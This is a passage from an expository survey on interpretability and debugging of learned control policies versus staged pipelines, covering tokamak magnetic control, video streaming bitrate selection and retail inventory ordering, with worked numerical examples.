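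The three policies with this input had a considerably smaller current offset than three without it, but slightly higher shape errors. The researchers showed this only in simulation, and they plotted the results without giving a number for the reduction. The change also lacks the guarantee of a classical integral term, because a running average shrinks towards zero when the error is zero, whereas an integral keeps its value. The network also doesn't have to use the input as an integral controller would. In a conventional system, an engineer could adjust just the integral gain of the current loop.

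### Shortening the training

Each new task could take days or weeks to learn, partly because simulating a one-second discharge during training took about five hours. The policy also had to learn the stages of a discharge in order. In one task, it learned to hold and stretch the plasma, then stopped improving for a long time before it learned to form an X-point.

Tracey and colleagues divided the discharge into three segments. Some copies of the simulator started at the beginning of each segment, while others ran the full discharge so that the policy learned to connect the segments. This cut the training time needed to reach a reward of 96 out of 100 from about 40 hours to 10. A test on TCV showed no visible problems where the segments joined.

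Reusing an existing policy helped when the new task was similar. When the target moved down by 2 cm, the old policy earned a reward of 97.3 without retraining, close to its original 98.5. The reward fell to 33.5 with a shift of 20 cm, and starting from the old weights seemed to make retraining for that shift harder.

### Control without reconstruction on DIII-D

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. Their policy reads the magnetic sensors and coil currents and sends commands to the power supplies of 18 shaping coils 4,000 times a second. It replaces both the real-time reconstruction and the standard shape controller. DIII-D also has a faster loop for vertical stability, which operators can leave running. The researchers turned that loop off partway through one discharge, and the policy controlled the plasma equally well until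 the end.

Under the first policies, the plasma's outer edge moved towards the wall when the plasma was hotter than in training, and the coil currents were 15% too low in total. The shape error rose with plasma pressure. The simulated plasma cooled during every run, so the policies had trained mostly at low pressure, which could explain the error.

For the next policies, the researchers kept the temperature and density profiles constant within each run and varied them between runs, and the pressure-related error disappeared. These policies kept the plasma's shape within about 1.5 cm and its centre within 1 cm of their targets, although the vertical position of the X-point was typically about 4 cm off. They also trained on more starting states and a different reference discharge, so the change to the profiles may not account for the whole improvement.

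Subbotin and colleagues located the fault without intermediate outputs to inspect, by identifying the conditions in which the policy failed and tracing the failures to a gap in its training. But they could not replace only the part that handled high pressure, so they trained new policies. They did not compare these new policies directly with DIII-D's standard controller.

### Learning one calculation and keeping the rest

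A network can instead take over a single calculation. In *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control*, Wang, Mele and colleagues (2026) trained one to solve the inverse problem on TCV: finding the coil currents that should produce a requested plasma shape. Engineers normally do this before a discharge, using assumptions about the plasma's pressure and internal current. The network repeats the calculation during the discharge, using estimates of these quantities from real-time reconstruction. It was trained on about 2.2 million solved examples rather than by reinforcement learning, which took six hours on one processor.

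Classical controllers then produce the requested coil currents and stabilise the plasma's position. In one experiment, the shape error was about 7 mm once the plasma was diverted. For a symmetrical shape with two X-points, the method balanced the X-points better on average than two existing controllers did. For an asymmetrical shape, it did worse than a controller that used direct feedback on the plasma's shape. The network adjusts the currents when its estimates of the plasma change, but not in response to the remaining shape error.

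Amorisco, Pentland and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators*, kept that feedback on MAST Upgrade, a British tokamak. A virtual circuit is a set of coil-current changes designed to alter one feature of the shape, such as the position of an X-point, without altering the others. If S is a matrix that describes how each shape feature responds to each coil current, the controller finds the necessary current changes from

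ΔI = S⁺ΔP

where ΔP is the desired change in shape and S⁺ is a pseudoinverse, which plays the role of dividing by S. Engineers usually calculate S⁺ in advance for a few expected plasma states. The researchers used neural networks to predict the shape and recalculate S about every 5 milliseconds. The reconstruction, shape controller and safety limits did not change.

When Amorisco and colleagues controlled seven shape features at once, the plasma followed its targets less smoothly than before, and this structure helped them investigate why. They could see in the recorded matrices that two of the features were responding to the coils in almost the same way, so S⁺ turned small shape corrections into very large current requests. They have not proved that this caused the rough control, but they can limit the effect by changing the inversion step, without retraining the networks. They did not test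 whether their method is more accurate than the conventional one.

A staged system can still have faults that nobody explains. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found radial instabilities linked to their model of currents in the vessel wall. They never established the cause, but removing the vessel model from one calculation allowed the later experiments to succeed.

### Designing a discharge in simulation

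Reinforcement learning can also help engineers plan a discharge. They usually propose a sequence of targets, tune a controller and simulate the result, and repeat the process when it fails. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, trained one policy to follow many different targets in a simulation of the Chinese tokamak EAST. The policy controls the coil currents and gas supply as the plasma grows and becomes diverted, while a conventional controller handles vertical stability. The policy receives the plasma's shape and other quantities that a reconstruction would provide.

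Of 1,024 simulated scenarios, the policy produced a diverted plasma in 86% and kept it to the end in 58%. For target currents from 300 to 350 kA, only 28% lasted to the end. Most failures combined a high current with a narrow plasma. The researchers believe that many of these targets are impossible without additional heating, but the tests do not distinguish failures caused by impossible targets from those caused by limitations of the policy.

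The reward also influenced how the policy reached its targets. It included a large bonus for making the plasma diverted, and the policy stretched the plasma much faster than the targets specified around the time it became diverted. Adishchev and colleagues suggest that this makes the transition smoother and more stable. The faster stretching may also result from the bonus, which they designed to allow temporary departures from the other targets.

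They consider the policy accurate enough for planning but not for direct use on a tokamak, where they say a conventional controller can do better. Its lack of a readable internal stage matters less in planning because engineers can inspect the complete simulated discharge, including the shapes and coil currents, before deciding whether to try it.

### What operators can check, and what protects the machine

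The five systems differ in which readable quantities remain in the control loop:

| System | Output of the network | Role of reconstruction | Conventional control that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrave and colleagues, TCV | Coil voltages | None in the loop | Plasma formation before handover |
| Subbotin and colleagues, DIII-D | Power-supply commands | None in the loop | Optional fast vertical loop |
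| Wang and colleagues, TCV | Target coil currents | Supplies plasma properties | Coil-current and position control |
| Amorisco and colleagues, MAST Upgrade | Predicted shape, used to find its response to the coils | Supplies the shape error | Existing shape controller |
| Adishchev and colleagues, simulated EAST | Changes in coil currents and gas | Simulator supplies equivalent data | Vertical stabilisation |

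Even with reconstruction out of the control loop, operators can still reconstruct the plasma's shape after a discharge and compare it with the target, as Degrave and colleagues did. The comparison shows whether the shape was wrong, but not whether the policy misread the sensor data or chose the wrong response, because the policy never outputs its own estimate of the shape.

In a conventional system, engineers can check the estimate separately, although it may be wrong. For example, a discharge on MAST Upgrade ended early when it triggered a protection system for sensors in the wall, and the researchers suspected the real-time reconstruction had misjudged where the exhaust was striking. Tracey and colleagues propose giving such estimates to future policies as inputs. Operators could then check the estimates but still could not tell how the policy used them.

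Machine protection also has to remain separate from the policy. Degrave and colleagues trained their policy to avoid operating limits and the conditions that lead to disruptions, but they warn that this doesn't guarantee it will avoid them on a real tokamak. They advise adding a simpler backup controller or an interlock, a device that intervenes when it detects a dangerous condition, to machines that cannot tolerate certain disruptions. Subbotin and colleagues suggest activating machine protection whenever the plasma leaves the range covered in training.

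A separate protection system can cause a failure if engineers do not coordinate it with the new controller. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the controller began a planned early shutdown and lowered the plasma current quickly. The rapid fall triggered TCV's disruption detector, which disabled hardware and caused a real disruption. Wang and colleagues propose changing the detector's thresholds or coordinating planned shutdowns with the protection system in advance.

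## Video streaming: a learned policy turned back into readable rules

Streaming services send video in short pieces called chunks, and software has to choose the picture quality of each chunk before it knows how long the download will take. The usual system forecasts the connection speed and then plans which quality to request. In 2017, Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh replaced both steps with a neural policy called Pensieve. It did well in simulation, but in a large trial with real viewers it did not beat a simple rule. Other researchers trained a decision tree to copy Pensieve, which let them read much of its behaviour and improve it slightly.

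### Forecasting the download, then choosing the quality

The service compresses each chunk at several bitrates. In the video researchers used to test Pensieve, each chunk lasted four seconds and came in six bitrates, from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second (kbps). A higher bitrate usually gives a better picture but takes longer to download. The player stores downloaded chunks in a buffer and plays them from there, so the video stalls if the buffer runs empty.

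On a 3,000 kbps connection, a four-second chunk at 2,850 kbps takes 3.8 seconds to download, so the buffer grows by 0.2 seconds. A chunk at 4,300 kbps takes 5.7 seconds, so the buffer shrinks by 1.7 seconds. If the buffer is full, the player can download a few chunks at this higher bitrate before the video stalls.

The simplest approach is buffer-based control, which requests higher quality when the buffer is fuller and makes no forecast. The staged approach is model predictive control, the method that the staged racing drones used. One stage forecasts the connection speed, typically as the harmonic mean of the last five download speeds. This average gives slow downloads extra weight: for speeds of 1 and 4 it is 1.6, not 2.5. The controller then calculates what different choices for the next five to eight chunks would do to the buffer, and picks the sequence with the highest total score.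 In the form that Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019), in the preprint of *Learning in situ*, give, each chunk scores

score = Q − λ|Q − Q′| − μ · max(T − B, 0)

Q is the chunk's picture quality, Q′ is the previous chunk's quality, T is the download time and B is the number of seconds in the buffer, so the last term is the length of any stall. The weights λ and μ set how much viewers are assumed to dislike quality changes and stalls. After a stall, an engineer can compare the forecast with the actual download speed. If the forecast was accurate, the fault is probably in the controller or its weights.

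### One policy for both steps

Pensieve receives 25 numbers, including recent download speeds, the seconds in the buffer and the bitrate of the previous chunk. It maps these directly to a probability of choosing each of the six versions, without outputting a forecast of the connection speed. Its reward has the same three parts as the score above, but with bitrate in place of picture quality. Its developers trained it in a simulator that replayed recordings of real connection speeds.

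They reported gains of 12–25% over earlier methods. Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020) write in the final version of *Learning in situ* that such claims rested on recorded speeds or on real-world tests lasting only hours or days.

### A trial with real viewers

Yan and colleagues built Puffer, a free website that streams six television channels. It randomly assigned each visit to an algorithm, and viewers did not know which one they had. The main comparison ran for about eight months in 2019 and covered 637,189 streams, or 13.1 years of viewing.

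| Algorithm | Time stalled | Picture quality | Variation in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu (learned forecast, classical controller) | 0.13% | 16.64 dB | 0.74 dB |
| Model predictive control | 0.22% | 16.61 dB | 0.79 dB |
| Buffer-based control | 0.19% | 16.56 dB | 1.11 dB |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 dB | 1.05 dB |
| Cautious model predictive control | 0.12% | 16.01 dB | 0.98 dB |

Picture quality here is measured by SSIM, which is how closely the compressed picture matches the original. In half an hour of viewing, Pensieve stalled for about 3.1 seconds and buffer-based control for 3.4, but Pensieve's picture was worse. When Yan and colleagues analysed an earlier 8.5 years of viewing, they could not rule out chance as the cause of the difference in stalling between the two algorithms. On slow connections, which accounted for 82% of all stalls, Pensieve stalled less than buffer-based control,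 but again with considerably worse picture quality.

Chance matters so much because stalls are rare, occurring in only 3% of the streams in the earlier analysis. Even a year of viewing per algorithm would not be enough to statistically detect a 20% difference in stalling, which casts doubt on smaller gains from short real-world tests.

The trial did not isolate the effect of using one policy instead of two stages. Pensieve maximised bitrate, whereas the other algorithms used SSIM and received the SSIM of every available version. Pensieve also considered only the average bitrate of each version, although individual chunks vary in size. The researchers tried to give Pensieve a fair chance by asking its developers for advice, training six models and choosing the one that did best in manual tests. But they had to use the variant that handles many videos, whereas Pensieve's original evaluation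 had mostly used a single test video.

In *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020) also found a modest benefit in a much larger test of a similar policy at Facebook. According to Yan and colleagues, the policy raised the bitrate by 1.6% over 30 million streams and had no detectable effect on stalling.

### A learned forecast with a classical controller

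In Fugu, which the Puffer researchers designed, a small neural network forecasts how long each version of the coming chunks would take to download, and a separate classical controller uses the forecasts to plan five chunks ahead. Fugu differs from the ordinary predictive controller in the table only in its forecast, and it cut stalling from 0.22% to 0.13% with almost the same picture quality. Viewers with Fugu also stayed 5–9% longer on average. That increase came entirely from people who watched for more than three hours, and the researchers do not fully understand it.

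The network outputs a probability for each of 21 ranges of download time. Suppose the buffer holds 3 seconds and the previous chunk had a quality of 16 dB. A large version of the next chunk has a quality of 17 dB and a small one 15 dB. The large version has a 90% chance of arriving in 2 seconds and a 10% chance of taking 4, while the small one always arrives in time. Fugu weights the change in quality by λ = 1 and the seconds of stalling by μ = 100. If the controller used only the most likely time, the large version would score 17 − 1 = 16 and the small one 15 − 1 = 14, so it would pick the large one. With the full forecast, the large version has an expected stall of 0.1 seconds, which subtracts 10 points and lowers its score to 6, so the controller picks the small one. When the researchers ran a version of Fugu that forecast only a single time, video was stalled for three to nine times as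 large a share of viewing time.

Fugu worked because its forecaster learned from real downloads on Puffer; dividing the system into stages was not enough by itself. Yan and colleagues trained another copy of the forecaster on an emulated network, in which real software runs over replayed connection speeds. With real viewers, this copy did far worse than every other algorithm.

The separate forecast made that training practical. Every finished download provides the correct answer to an earlier forecast, so the network can learn from ordinary logs. A policy like Pensieve needs an environment that responds to its choices, and real viewers provide a very noisy one. The researchers estimate that it takes about two years of viewing to reliably distinguish two algorithms whose performance differs by 15%. Engineers can also check the learned part within seconds by comparing each forecast with the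 actual download time.

### Gains measured in simulation

The algorithms ranked differently in emulation than they did with real viewers. In emulation, Pensieve stalled least, and almost every algorithm offered a reasonable compromise between stalling and quality. With real viewers, Fugu did better than most of the others on both.

Unrepresentative recordings are one possible reason, but when Yan and colleagues retrained one of the existing algorithms, evidently Pensieve, on connection speeds recorded on Puffer, its results were similar. Replaying a recording leaves out part of how a network behaves. For example, the measured speed depends partly on file size, so a recording made with one sequence of chunks does not show exactly what speeds another sequence would have had.

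The drone policies transferred better from simulation. Engineers could measure the drone and vary its physical parameters, but Yan and colleagues do not know the true range of internet connections, so they cannot be sure what to vary. A simulated gain for a streaming policy is therefore a reason to run a trial with real viewers, but weak evidence of what the trial will find.

### Copying a policy into a decision tree

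Distillation into rules fits a readable model to a trained policy's decisions. A single round of copying has the usual weakness of imitation learning, that small mistakes lead to unfamiliar situations. The procedure that Kohler and colleagues set out therefore repeats the copying:

1. Run the neural policy and record each situation with the action it chose.
2. Fit a decision tree to these records.
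3. Run the tree and collect the situations it reaches.
4. Ask the neural policy what it would do in each of them, and add the answers to the records.
5. Fit a new tree to all the records, and repeat from step 3.

As a small invented example, take a player with only two versions of each four-second chunk, low (750 kbps) and high (4,300 kbps). The neural policy's first run gives four records:

| Seconds in buffer | Connection speed (kbps) | Choice |
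|---|---|---|
| 18 | 4,000 | High |
| 12 | 3,000 | High |
| 14 | 1,000 | Low |
| 9 | 1,500 | Low |

One question separates them perfectly: is the speed above 2,250 kbps? The tree requests the high version if it is, and ignores the buffer.

Now the tree runs on a 2,500 kbps connection with 12 seconds in the buffer. It requests the high version every time. Each chunk takes 6.9 seconds to download and adds only 4 seconds of video, so the buffer falls to 9.1, then 6.2, then 3.4 seconds. The next chunk would stall the video for about 3.5 seconds. Given the same four situations, the neural policy chooses high at 12 seconds and low at the other three. In its own run, it would have switched to low at 9.1 seconds, and the buffer would not have drained any further.

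The new tree requests the low version if the buffer holds less than about 10.6 seconds. Otherwise, it requests the high version only if the speed is above 1,750 kbps. It learned to protect the buffer because the records now include situations caused by the first tree's mistake.

Some mistakes matter more than others, so engineers can give important situations more weight. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*, use the weight

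w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the expected return from situation s under the neural policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if it takes action a first (not picture quality). The weight is the cost of the worst possible choice. If V is 10 and the worst choice leads to −20, the weight is 30. If V is 40 and the worst choice still leads to 38, the weight is 2, and the tree can afford to be wrong. This step improved viewing quality on 73% of the recorded connections that Meng and colleagues tested.

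### Pensieve as a tree

Some of the same researchers had earlier built PiTree, which converts streaming algorithms into decision trees. Their later system, Metis, also uses the trees to explain and debug policies. For Pensieve, the full tree had up to 1,000 leaves, or end points. Meng and colleagues pruned it to 200 by removing the branches that contributed least to accuracy. The pruned tree made the same choice as Pensieve 84.3% of the time, and its average viewing quality, measured by Pensieve's own reward, was within 0.6% of the original. Quality stayed this close because many of the disagreements were between similar bitrates.

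The tree also added just 0.06 seconds to the loading time of a web page on a 1,200 kbps connection, compared with 9.4 seconds for Pensieve.

The top two layers of the tree test only the bitrate of the previous chunk, which existing algorithms had not emphasised. Meng and colleagues therefore connected this input directly to the last layer of Pensieve's network and retrained it. Average viewing quality rose by 5.1% on their test data.

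They also investigated a fault that other researchers had noticed. Pensieve rarely chose two of its six bitrates, 1,200 and 2,850 kbps, even when one of them was clearly suitable. On a steady 3,000 kbps connection, the best choice is to stay at 2,850 kbps, but Pensieve chose it only 0.4% of the time. It switched between 1,850 and 4,300 kbps instead. Switching gains almost nothing because the connection limits the average bitrate either way, and each switch incurs a penalty.

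Meng and colleagues suggest two possible causes but tested neither. Training may have reinforced four bitrates that already worked fairly well, so that Pensieve gradually stopped choosing the others. Pensieve also gave no bitrate a high probability, which suggests that it may not have been trained on such steady connections. The fault did not always hurt performance badly. Pensieve had a similar problem on a 1,300 kbps connection but scored 0.983, compared with 1.050 for buffer-based control and 0.803 for a cautious predictive controller.

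Meng and colleagues repaired the tree rather than the network. Repairing the network would have meant changing the reward and retraining for hours or days, with no assurance that the new policy would use the missing bitrates. To repair the tree, they duplicated the few records in which Pensieve had chosen those bitrates until each bitrate made up about 1% of the data, then refitted the tree, which takes less than a minute. The new tree beat Pensieve by about 1% on average.

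This repair took little effort, but it was not strictly local, because refitting can change any branch. The original tree copied the switching faithfully. The researchers exposed the fault by counting choices and testing steady connections, which they could have done with the network alone. The measured gain is in overall quality, so it does not show that the switching stopped. All these tests used recorded connections, and a difference of 1% is far too small for a trial the size of Puffer to confirm. Meng and colleagues reply that even 1% matters to a provider with enormous numbers of viewers.

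### When a readable copy can mislead

A tree that agrees with Pensieve 84.3% of the time chooses differently in about one decision in six. The average doesn't show where these differences occur. Rare situations, such as a sudden loss of signal, seldom appear in the recordings, and pruning may remove the branches that handle them. Giving extra weight to situations where a bad choice does more harm helps only if the recordings include those situations. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations can be wrong and that nobody has established how well the trees handle new conditions.

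How much this matters depends on which model makes the decisions. If the service runs the tree, engineers can read the exact rules that the player follows, and any difference from Pensieve affects only performance. If the service keeps running the network, the tree is only an approximation, and its rules may not be the ones the network uses, as in the COMPAS example.

Even a deployed tree may be hard to understand as a whole, since one with 200 leaves contains 199 questions. Software can help by checking a specific property, such as whether the policy ever requests 4,300 kbps when the buffer holds less than two seconds of video. Kohler and colleagues timed such checks on small neural policies and found that larger networks took longer to check.

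Pensieve was also fairly easy to copy, since it has only 25 inputs and six actions. In tests by Kohler and colleagues, the number of inputs was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be. Some fairly readable policies could play the Atari game Pong, which they described with 20 numbers, but none of their small policies could master Seaquest, which they described with 180. Meng and colleagues say that an ordinary tree also cannot faithfully copy a network with an internal memory, because the network's decisions depend on information that is not among the tree's inputs.

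Those inputs also have to mean something to a reader. A rule that tests whether the buffer is above ten seconds is readable, unlike one that tests whether pixel 4,017 is brighter than 0.3. For a policy that works from images, engineers first need a component that turns pixels into objects. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) describes such a system, built for two Atari games. In Boxing, a neural policy that received the true positions of the objects scored 93.0, and rules copied from it scored 91.2. When a learned detector supplied the positions instead, the neural policy scored 65.0 and the rules 51.8. Most of the loss came from the detector, so the readable system again had separate stages, with errors in one affecting the next.

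In Pong, the quality of the rules depended heavily on which network they were copied from, and a good network did not guarantee good rules. With true positions, one network scored 19.0 and its rules scored 15.0. Another network scored 17.0, but its rules scored −15.8, not far from the −20.7 of random play. Each figure is an average of only five games, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

### Looking inside the network instead

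Saliency maps are meant to explain a neural policy without copying it, by highlighting the inputs for which a small change would most affect the output. Attention maps show how much weight some networks give to each part of their input. Both are easy to look at, but neither is strong evidence of why a policy acted.

A saliency map can mark an input as irrelevant even when the policy depends on it. Under the rule from the worked example, the player requests the high version when the buffer holds 18 seconds and the connection is fast. A slightly smaller buffer would not change that, so the map would mark the buffer as irrelevant. But the player would request the low version if the buffer held 5 seconds. A map also shows which inputs a policy is sensitive to but not the rule it applies, so it could look the same for a policy that lowers quality when the buffer is short and one that wrongly raises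 it. Attention weights have a similar weakness, because later layers may not use an input that received a large weight.

Grandien and colleagues say that explanations built after training often fail to reflect what the policy does. Meng and colleagues provide some related evidence by comparing their trees with LIME, a method that fits simple linear formulas to a model's behaviour around particular inputs, and with a similar method. The trees' error rates in predicting the networks' choices were lower by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. A more direct test of any explanation is to make a realistic change to the input it identifies and see whether the action changes as predicted.

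Another approach is to train the network so that its own parts are easier to separate. Engineers can build readable structure into a policy from the start, as in the stock-ordering case, or they can encourage it to emerge. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, did the latter by giving each neuron a position and penalising long connections:

penalty = λ Σ log(1 + d|w|)

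Here w is the weight of a connection, d is its length minus a constant, and λ now sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the logarithm, the penalty is smaller for a few strong connections than for many weak ones. With d = 1, two weights of 1 give a total penalty of 1.39, while a single weight of 2 gives 1.10. During training, the program also swaps the positions of neurons when this shortens the important connections.

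Soligo and colleagues tested this on policies that move through small grids towards a goal. The networks separated into modules, or groups of closely connected neurons, that handled different directions of movement, such as left–right and up–down. The researchers wrote a program to detect the modules automatically, then checked what each one did by altering its weights and running the policy again. This tests whether a part of the network affects behaviour, which a saliency map does not do, and it examines the policy itself rather than a distilled copy.

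The separation moderately reduced the success rate. As the penalty grew, the networks also gave more priority to the goal and less to the moving obstacles, so a more clearly separated network could be worse at avoiding them. The grids had at most 18 cells, and the networks had only 64 hidden neurons. An engineer who knows that a module controls left–right movement knows where to look for a fault, but not which rule the module follows.

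## Stock ordering: one policy instead of forecast then optimise

A retailer has to order stock before it knows how much customers will buy. In the usual staged system, one stage forecasts demand and another uses the forecast to choose an order. Amazon and Alibaba have each trained a single neural policy to choose the order instead. In a randomised trial, Amazon held about 12% less stock with its policy than with its staged system, with no measurable loss of revenue. Alibaba's policy, DeepStock, calculates a target stock level as a step in choosing each order. Engineers can check this target without having to distil the trained policy into rules, which is what researchers did for video streaming.

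### What the forecast passes on

Suppose a shop places one order for the coming week. Demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Each unit of unmet demand costs 0.90 in lost profit, and each unsold unit costs 0.10 in storage. If the shop orders Q units and demand is D, the expected cost is

cost(Q) = 0.9 · E[max(D − Q, 0)] + 0.1 · E[max(Q − D, 0)]

If the forecasting stage passes on only the mean, the shop orders 100 units. The average shortage and average surplus are then both 7.98 units, and the expected cost is 7.98. The shop would do better to keep adding units until the chance of selling the next one falls to 10%, where the expected gain from another unit (0.1 × 0.9) equals the expected loss (0.9 × 0.1). This happens at about 126 units, the 90% quantile, which demand stays below nine times out of ten. The average shortage then falls to 0.95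 units, the average surplus rises to 26.6, and the expected cost falls to 3.51.

Separate stages can achieve the same saving if the forecasting stage passes on the 90% quantile instead of the mean. Engineers can also train that stage on the cost formula above, with the forecast in place of Q. This formula is known as the quantile loss. The stage's training target then matches the cost of the final decision, unlike the disparity target that made car detection worse. The quantile is also easy to check, because demand should exceed it in about 10% of weeks.

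Real ordering is harder because unsold stock carries over to the next week and deliveries take time. In *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025) measured how much an end-to-end policy could still gain over a staged system that used quantile forecasts. They used 33,000 weekly sales histories from an Ecuadorian grocer and generated prices and costs for the products. In the staged system, a neural network forecast several quantiles of demand, and a formula selected the one that suited each product's costs. The end-to-end policy computed an order directly from past demand, the weeks left until Christmas, the product's prices and costs, and the current stock.

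The policy earned 0.62% more over 85 weeks, and 0.85% more over a 156-week period that included an earthquake. It held less stock throughout, especially around Christmas. The staged system planned only one week ahead, so it ignored the cost of keeping unsold stock after the peak. Planning further ahead might have recovered some of the difference. Deliveries also arrived immediately in this test, which made the problem easier to solve with a formula. *Neural Inventory Control in Networks via Hindsight Differentiable Policy Optimization* (Alvo, Russo and Kanoria, 2023) used data from the same grocer, and its staged systems forecast demand over the whole delivery time. Its policy consistently beat several quantile-based rules when customers did not wait for missing items.

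### Replaying history at Amazon

Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, trained Amazon's ordering policy by replaying past sales. The replay starts with some stock. Each week, the policy places an order and the replay subtracts that week's past demand. Madeka and colleagues assume that a retailer's orders, unlike a video player's requests, do not affect demand, prices or delivery times in the replay, so the same history can test any ordering policy.

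Sales records understate demand when a product runs out. Amazon still records how many people view the product's page, so the researchers estimate the missing demand from those views:

demand = units sold + conversion rate × views while out of stock

For example, if a product sold 60 units before running out and then received 1,000 more views, a conversion rate of 4% would give an estimated demand of 100 units.

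Under ideal conditions, replay can evaluate many policies reliably. Suppose the researchers test |Θ| candidate policies on n independent products over T weeks. Madeka and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, each policy's average replayed reward is within

T(Rmax − Rmin) √( ln(2|Θ|/δ) / 2n )

of its true expected reward, where Rmax and Rmin are the highest and lowest possible rewards in a week. Four times as many products halve this margin, while a thousand times as many policies add only about 7 to the logarithm. Errors in the estimated demand widen the margin. Real products are not fully independent either, since a holiday or a recession affects many of them at once.

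The replay also makes training easier. The reward is revenue from sales minus the cost of purchases, and stock changes by addition and subtraction, so a program can calculate how a small change in any order would have changed the total reward. An extra unit that costs 6 adds 4 to the reward if it later sells for 10, and subtracts 6 if it never sells. The program traces these effects back to the network's weights and adjusts the weights to increase the reward. Most reinforcement learning methods have to estimate these effects by trying different orders and comparing the results.

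Madeka and colleagues trained their policy on 104 weeks of data from 80,000 products and tested it on the last 19 weeks. They scored each system as a percentage of the reward that perfect knowledge of the future would earn. When all systems began with the stock the standard staged system would have held, that system scored 65.5 and the policy 79.3, a gain of 21% (the paper's text gives 23%). A simple adjustment to the staged system's target, based on delivery times, raised its score to 74.3, which closed almost two-thirds of the gap without a neural policy. Two general-purpose reinforcement learning methods scored about 71, less than the adjusted staged system. In the replay, suppliers delivered every order in full and there were no minimum order sizes.

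The real-world trial is stronger evidence. Amazon randomly assigned 10,000 products to either the policy or its existing staged system for 26 weeks. The policy reduced stock by 12%, give or take 6 points, with no statistically significant difference in revenue. Because the assignment was random, other differences between the products are unlikely to explain the result. But the trial did not include the adjusted staged system, so it does not show how much of the reduction required a single policy.

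The policy outputs an order quantity, which the program scales by the product's recent average demand. Madeka and colleagues chose not to use a target stock level because rules that always order up to a target are known to be suboptimal when customers do not wait for out-of-stock items and delivery times vary. An engineer who questions an order therefore has no target to compare with the current stock.

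### A stock target inside the policy

*DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba put a target back. The researchers say that standard deep reinforcement learning produces orders that are difficult to interpret and, more seriously, that its results depend heavily on hyperparameters, settings such as the size of each training step that engineers must choose before training. Each of the two standard methods they tested has at least ten hyperparameters that may need adjusting. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) also warns that small implementation choices can decide whether training works at all. In one earlier study that Alvo and colleagues cite, generic methods came within 3.0–6.7% of the lowest possible cost only after researchers chose the best of 250 settings for each problem.

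DeepStock's network does not output an order directly. It outputs five coefficients, c₁ to c₅, and ordinary arithmetic does the rest:

target = c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + c₃f₁ + c₄f₂ + c₅

order = max(target − stock, 0)

Here h₁ and h₂ are short-term and long-term past demand, f₁ and f₂ are short-term and long-term forecasts, and stock includes units already on the way. Xie and colleagues call the target a "base stock", the established term in inventory theory. The network chooses the coefficients using the product's stock and 190 numbers describing the product, such as its category, supplier and upcoming promotions. The policy still uses the forecasts as inputs, so DeepStock mainly replaces the optimisation stage.

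The demand terms also let one network serve products with very different sales volumes. The program rescales each product's changing inputs before the network receives them, so a product that sells 10 units a week can look similar to one that sells 10,000. Multiplying the coefficients by actual demand restores each product's original scale.

With these formulas, the policy can still learn any ordering rule that a plain network could learn. If the best order is 450 units and the stock is 150, the network can set the first four coefficients to zero and c₅ to 600. Subtracting the stock then gives 450. The network receives the stock level as an input, so it can offset the subtraction in every situation.

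Because of that freedom, the target may not be a sensible stock level. The network could, for example, raise the target whenever stock rose, which would defeat the target's purpose. Engineers can test for this by changing only the stock input and checking whether the target stays roughly constant. A large coefficient also does not prove that an input was important. If past demand and the forecast are both 100, coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 contribute the same total as 0.3 and 0.7.

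The structure still helps training by giving the network a sensible starting point. If the target hardly varies, the policy orders less when stock is high. In experiments with artificial demand, adding the target kept stock within a narrower range, so the policy visited each situation more often and learned the value of each one faster. The target improved results on test data in eight of nine comparisons. Without the target, PPO, a standard method, needed 32 hyperparameter trials to overtake Amazon's training method in one setting, but only seven when both methods used it.

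### Tracing one excessive order

In this example with invented numbers, a product normally sells 100 units a week, and the retailer has 150 in stock or on the way. Someone cancels a promotion but leaves it in the calendar, so the short-term forecast is 300 units a week. A staged system, a plain policy and DeepStock each order 450 units, although 130 would have been enough.

In the staged system, the forecasting stage passes on a demand quantile of 600 units for the period that the order has to cover, and the optimisation stage subtracts the 150 in stock to get an order of 450. An engineer can tell that the fault is in the forecast because the quantile is usually about 280. Correcting the calendar reduces the order to 130.

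The plain policy outputs only the number 450. The engineer can still look through its inputs and may notice the promotion. A good test would be to remove the promotion and run the policy again. If the order falls to about 130, it is fairly clear that the promotion was the cause. But an engineer who does not suspect the promotion may have nearly 200 inputs to try, and some may affect the order only in combination.

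DeepStock outputs coefficients of 0.5, 0.4, 1.6, 0.2 and 10, so its target is

0.5 × 100 + 0.4 × 100 + 1.6 × 300 + 0.2 × 100 + 10 = 600

The engineer can see that the short-term forecast accounts for 480 of the 600 units in the target. With the correct forecast of 100 and the same coefficients, the target would be 280 and the order 130. But the network also takes the forecast as an input, so the engineer has to rerun the network to see whether the coefficients change.

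Suppose instead that the forecast was correct but the network gave it a coefficient of 4.8. The target would again be 600. The engineer could trace the fault to the network but could not tell why it produced 4.8. In the staged system, a similar fault in the optimisation stage might come from a wrong shortage cost, which the engineer could read and correct. With DeepStock, the engineer could cap the target for this product or retrain the network, but retraining could also change the orders for other products.

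### How much the structure helped

Xie and colleagues compared policies with and without the structure on Alibaba's data. They trained the policies on 50,000 product histories from July to September 2024 and tested them on 5,000 from February to April 2025. The stockout rate is the percentage of days that end with no stock left. Turnover time is average stock divided by average daily sales, which is roughly how many days a unit stays in the warehouse.

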